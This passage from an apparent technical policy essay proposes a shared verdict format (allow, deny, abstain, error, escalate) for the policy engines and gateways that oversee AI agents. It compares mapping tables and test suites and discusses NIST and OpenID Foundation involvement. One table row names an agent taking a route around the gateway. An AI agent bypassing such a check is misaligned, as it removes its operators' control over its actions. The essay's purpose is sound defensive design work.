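Proposals for a shared verdict contract vary widely in scope. The smallest is a core of five values: allow, deny, abstain, error and escalate. Another lets each product keep its own replies but has the vendor publish how they map to those values. The most ambitious adds duties for the receiver and tests whether products fulfil them.

| | Core values | Published mapping | Full contract with tests |
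|---|---|---|---|
| What the vendor does | Returns one of the five values | Documents what each existing reply means | Returns the values, fulfils the duties and passes the tests |
| When the policy engine times out | The gateway receives `error` | The adapter's developer learns how to recognise a timeout, or that it isn't possible | The gateway must block or hold the action, and a test confirms that it does |
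| What can still go wrong | Two gateways treat `error` differently | The mapping is wrong or out of date | The agent has a route around the gateway |
| Amount of work | Moderate | Small, but repeated when replies change | Large, with a continuing cost for testing |

A published mapping is the easiest to start with because the vendor doesn't have to change its product. For Cedar, it might look like this:

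| Cedar's reply | Core value |
|---|---|
| "Deny", with a forbid rule listed as the reason | Deny |
| "Deny", with no rules and no errors listed | Abstain |
| "Deny", with no rules listed but at least one error | Error |
| "Allow", with at least one error | Allow or error, depending on the company's policy |

In the last line, the failed rule might have been a prohibition, so a cautious company would treat the reply as an error, while another might accept it for harmless actions. The mapping is useful because it shows the developer that choice before an incident. If a product returns the same status after a refusal and a timeout, its vendor would have to publish "deny or error, cannot distinguish", and customers could compare it with competitors that distinguish the two.

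The core values solve more of the problem because the gateway can read the distinction without product-specific knowledge. They should come with separate fields for the reason and for whether the action ran. Without those fields, an audit-only refusal would still look like a blocked action, and an agent couldn't tell a missing login from a used-up quota.

Testing the full contract would take fairly little computing. At each checkpoint, a test suite could return allow, deny, abstain and escalate, then cause each of the five kinds of failure described earlier, from a timeout to an unreadable reply. Microsoft's specification has eight checkpoints, so these nine cases would give 72 tests for a host. Each test would check whether the action ran and what the log recorded. Agreeing on the right outcome for each test would be harder, particularly for an abstention or an unanswered request for approval.

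A company with a few tools and one gateway doesn't need a full contract to oversee its agents. It can fail closed, preserve the original replies and test its adapters. The core values and mappings would still save it work, and they seem worth adopting even without better evidence of past harm, because they take little effort to adopt and don't change local decisions. The full contract makes most sense when one organisation's gateway has to enforce another's verdict, or when an action can't be undone, as with a large payment.

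### Who could maintain it

The OpenID Foundation is an obvious candidate to define a shared verdict contract because it already maintains AuthZEN through a working group. Its group on AI and identity also contributed *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) to the US government's consultation on agent security. The foundation could define standard error and abstention codes for the AuthZEN context without changing the true-or-false decision. OASIS has more experience with the four-valued alternative, but it would need to persuade makers of agent tools to use it. Microsoft can revise its specification faster than either, though competitors may hesitate to depend on a format that one vendor controls.

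NIST could help develop a shared verdict contract without owning the specification. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and funds research on agent identity and security. NIST plans voluntary guidelines, but its published outline doesn't mention a verdict format. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the initiative in February. By October, NIST was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently for the same body.

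A related NIST project is closer to the subject. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its February list of candidate standards included MCP and the authorization standard OAuth, but not AuthZEN. In August, after public comments, NIST described AuthZEN as a standardised interface for communicating with decision and enforcement points. The series of posts continued on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

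NIST is also working on the records that investigators need. Its November 2026 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. The bulletin identifies areas for further work, including collecting evidence, sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A common value for "the check did not finish" would fit within that work.

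Booth and colleagues proposed a project to produce a practice guide based on commercial products that NIST sets up in its laboratory. The project would be a good place to try a small verdict contract. Engineers could connect one vendor's policy engine to another's gateway, switch the engine off and see whether the gateway records an error or a refusal.
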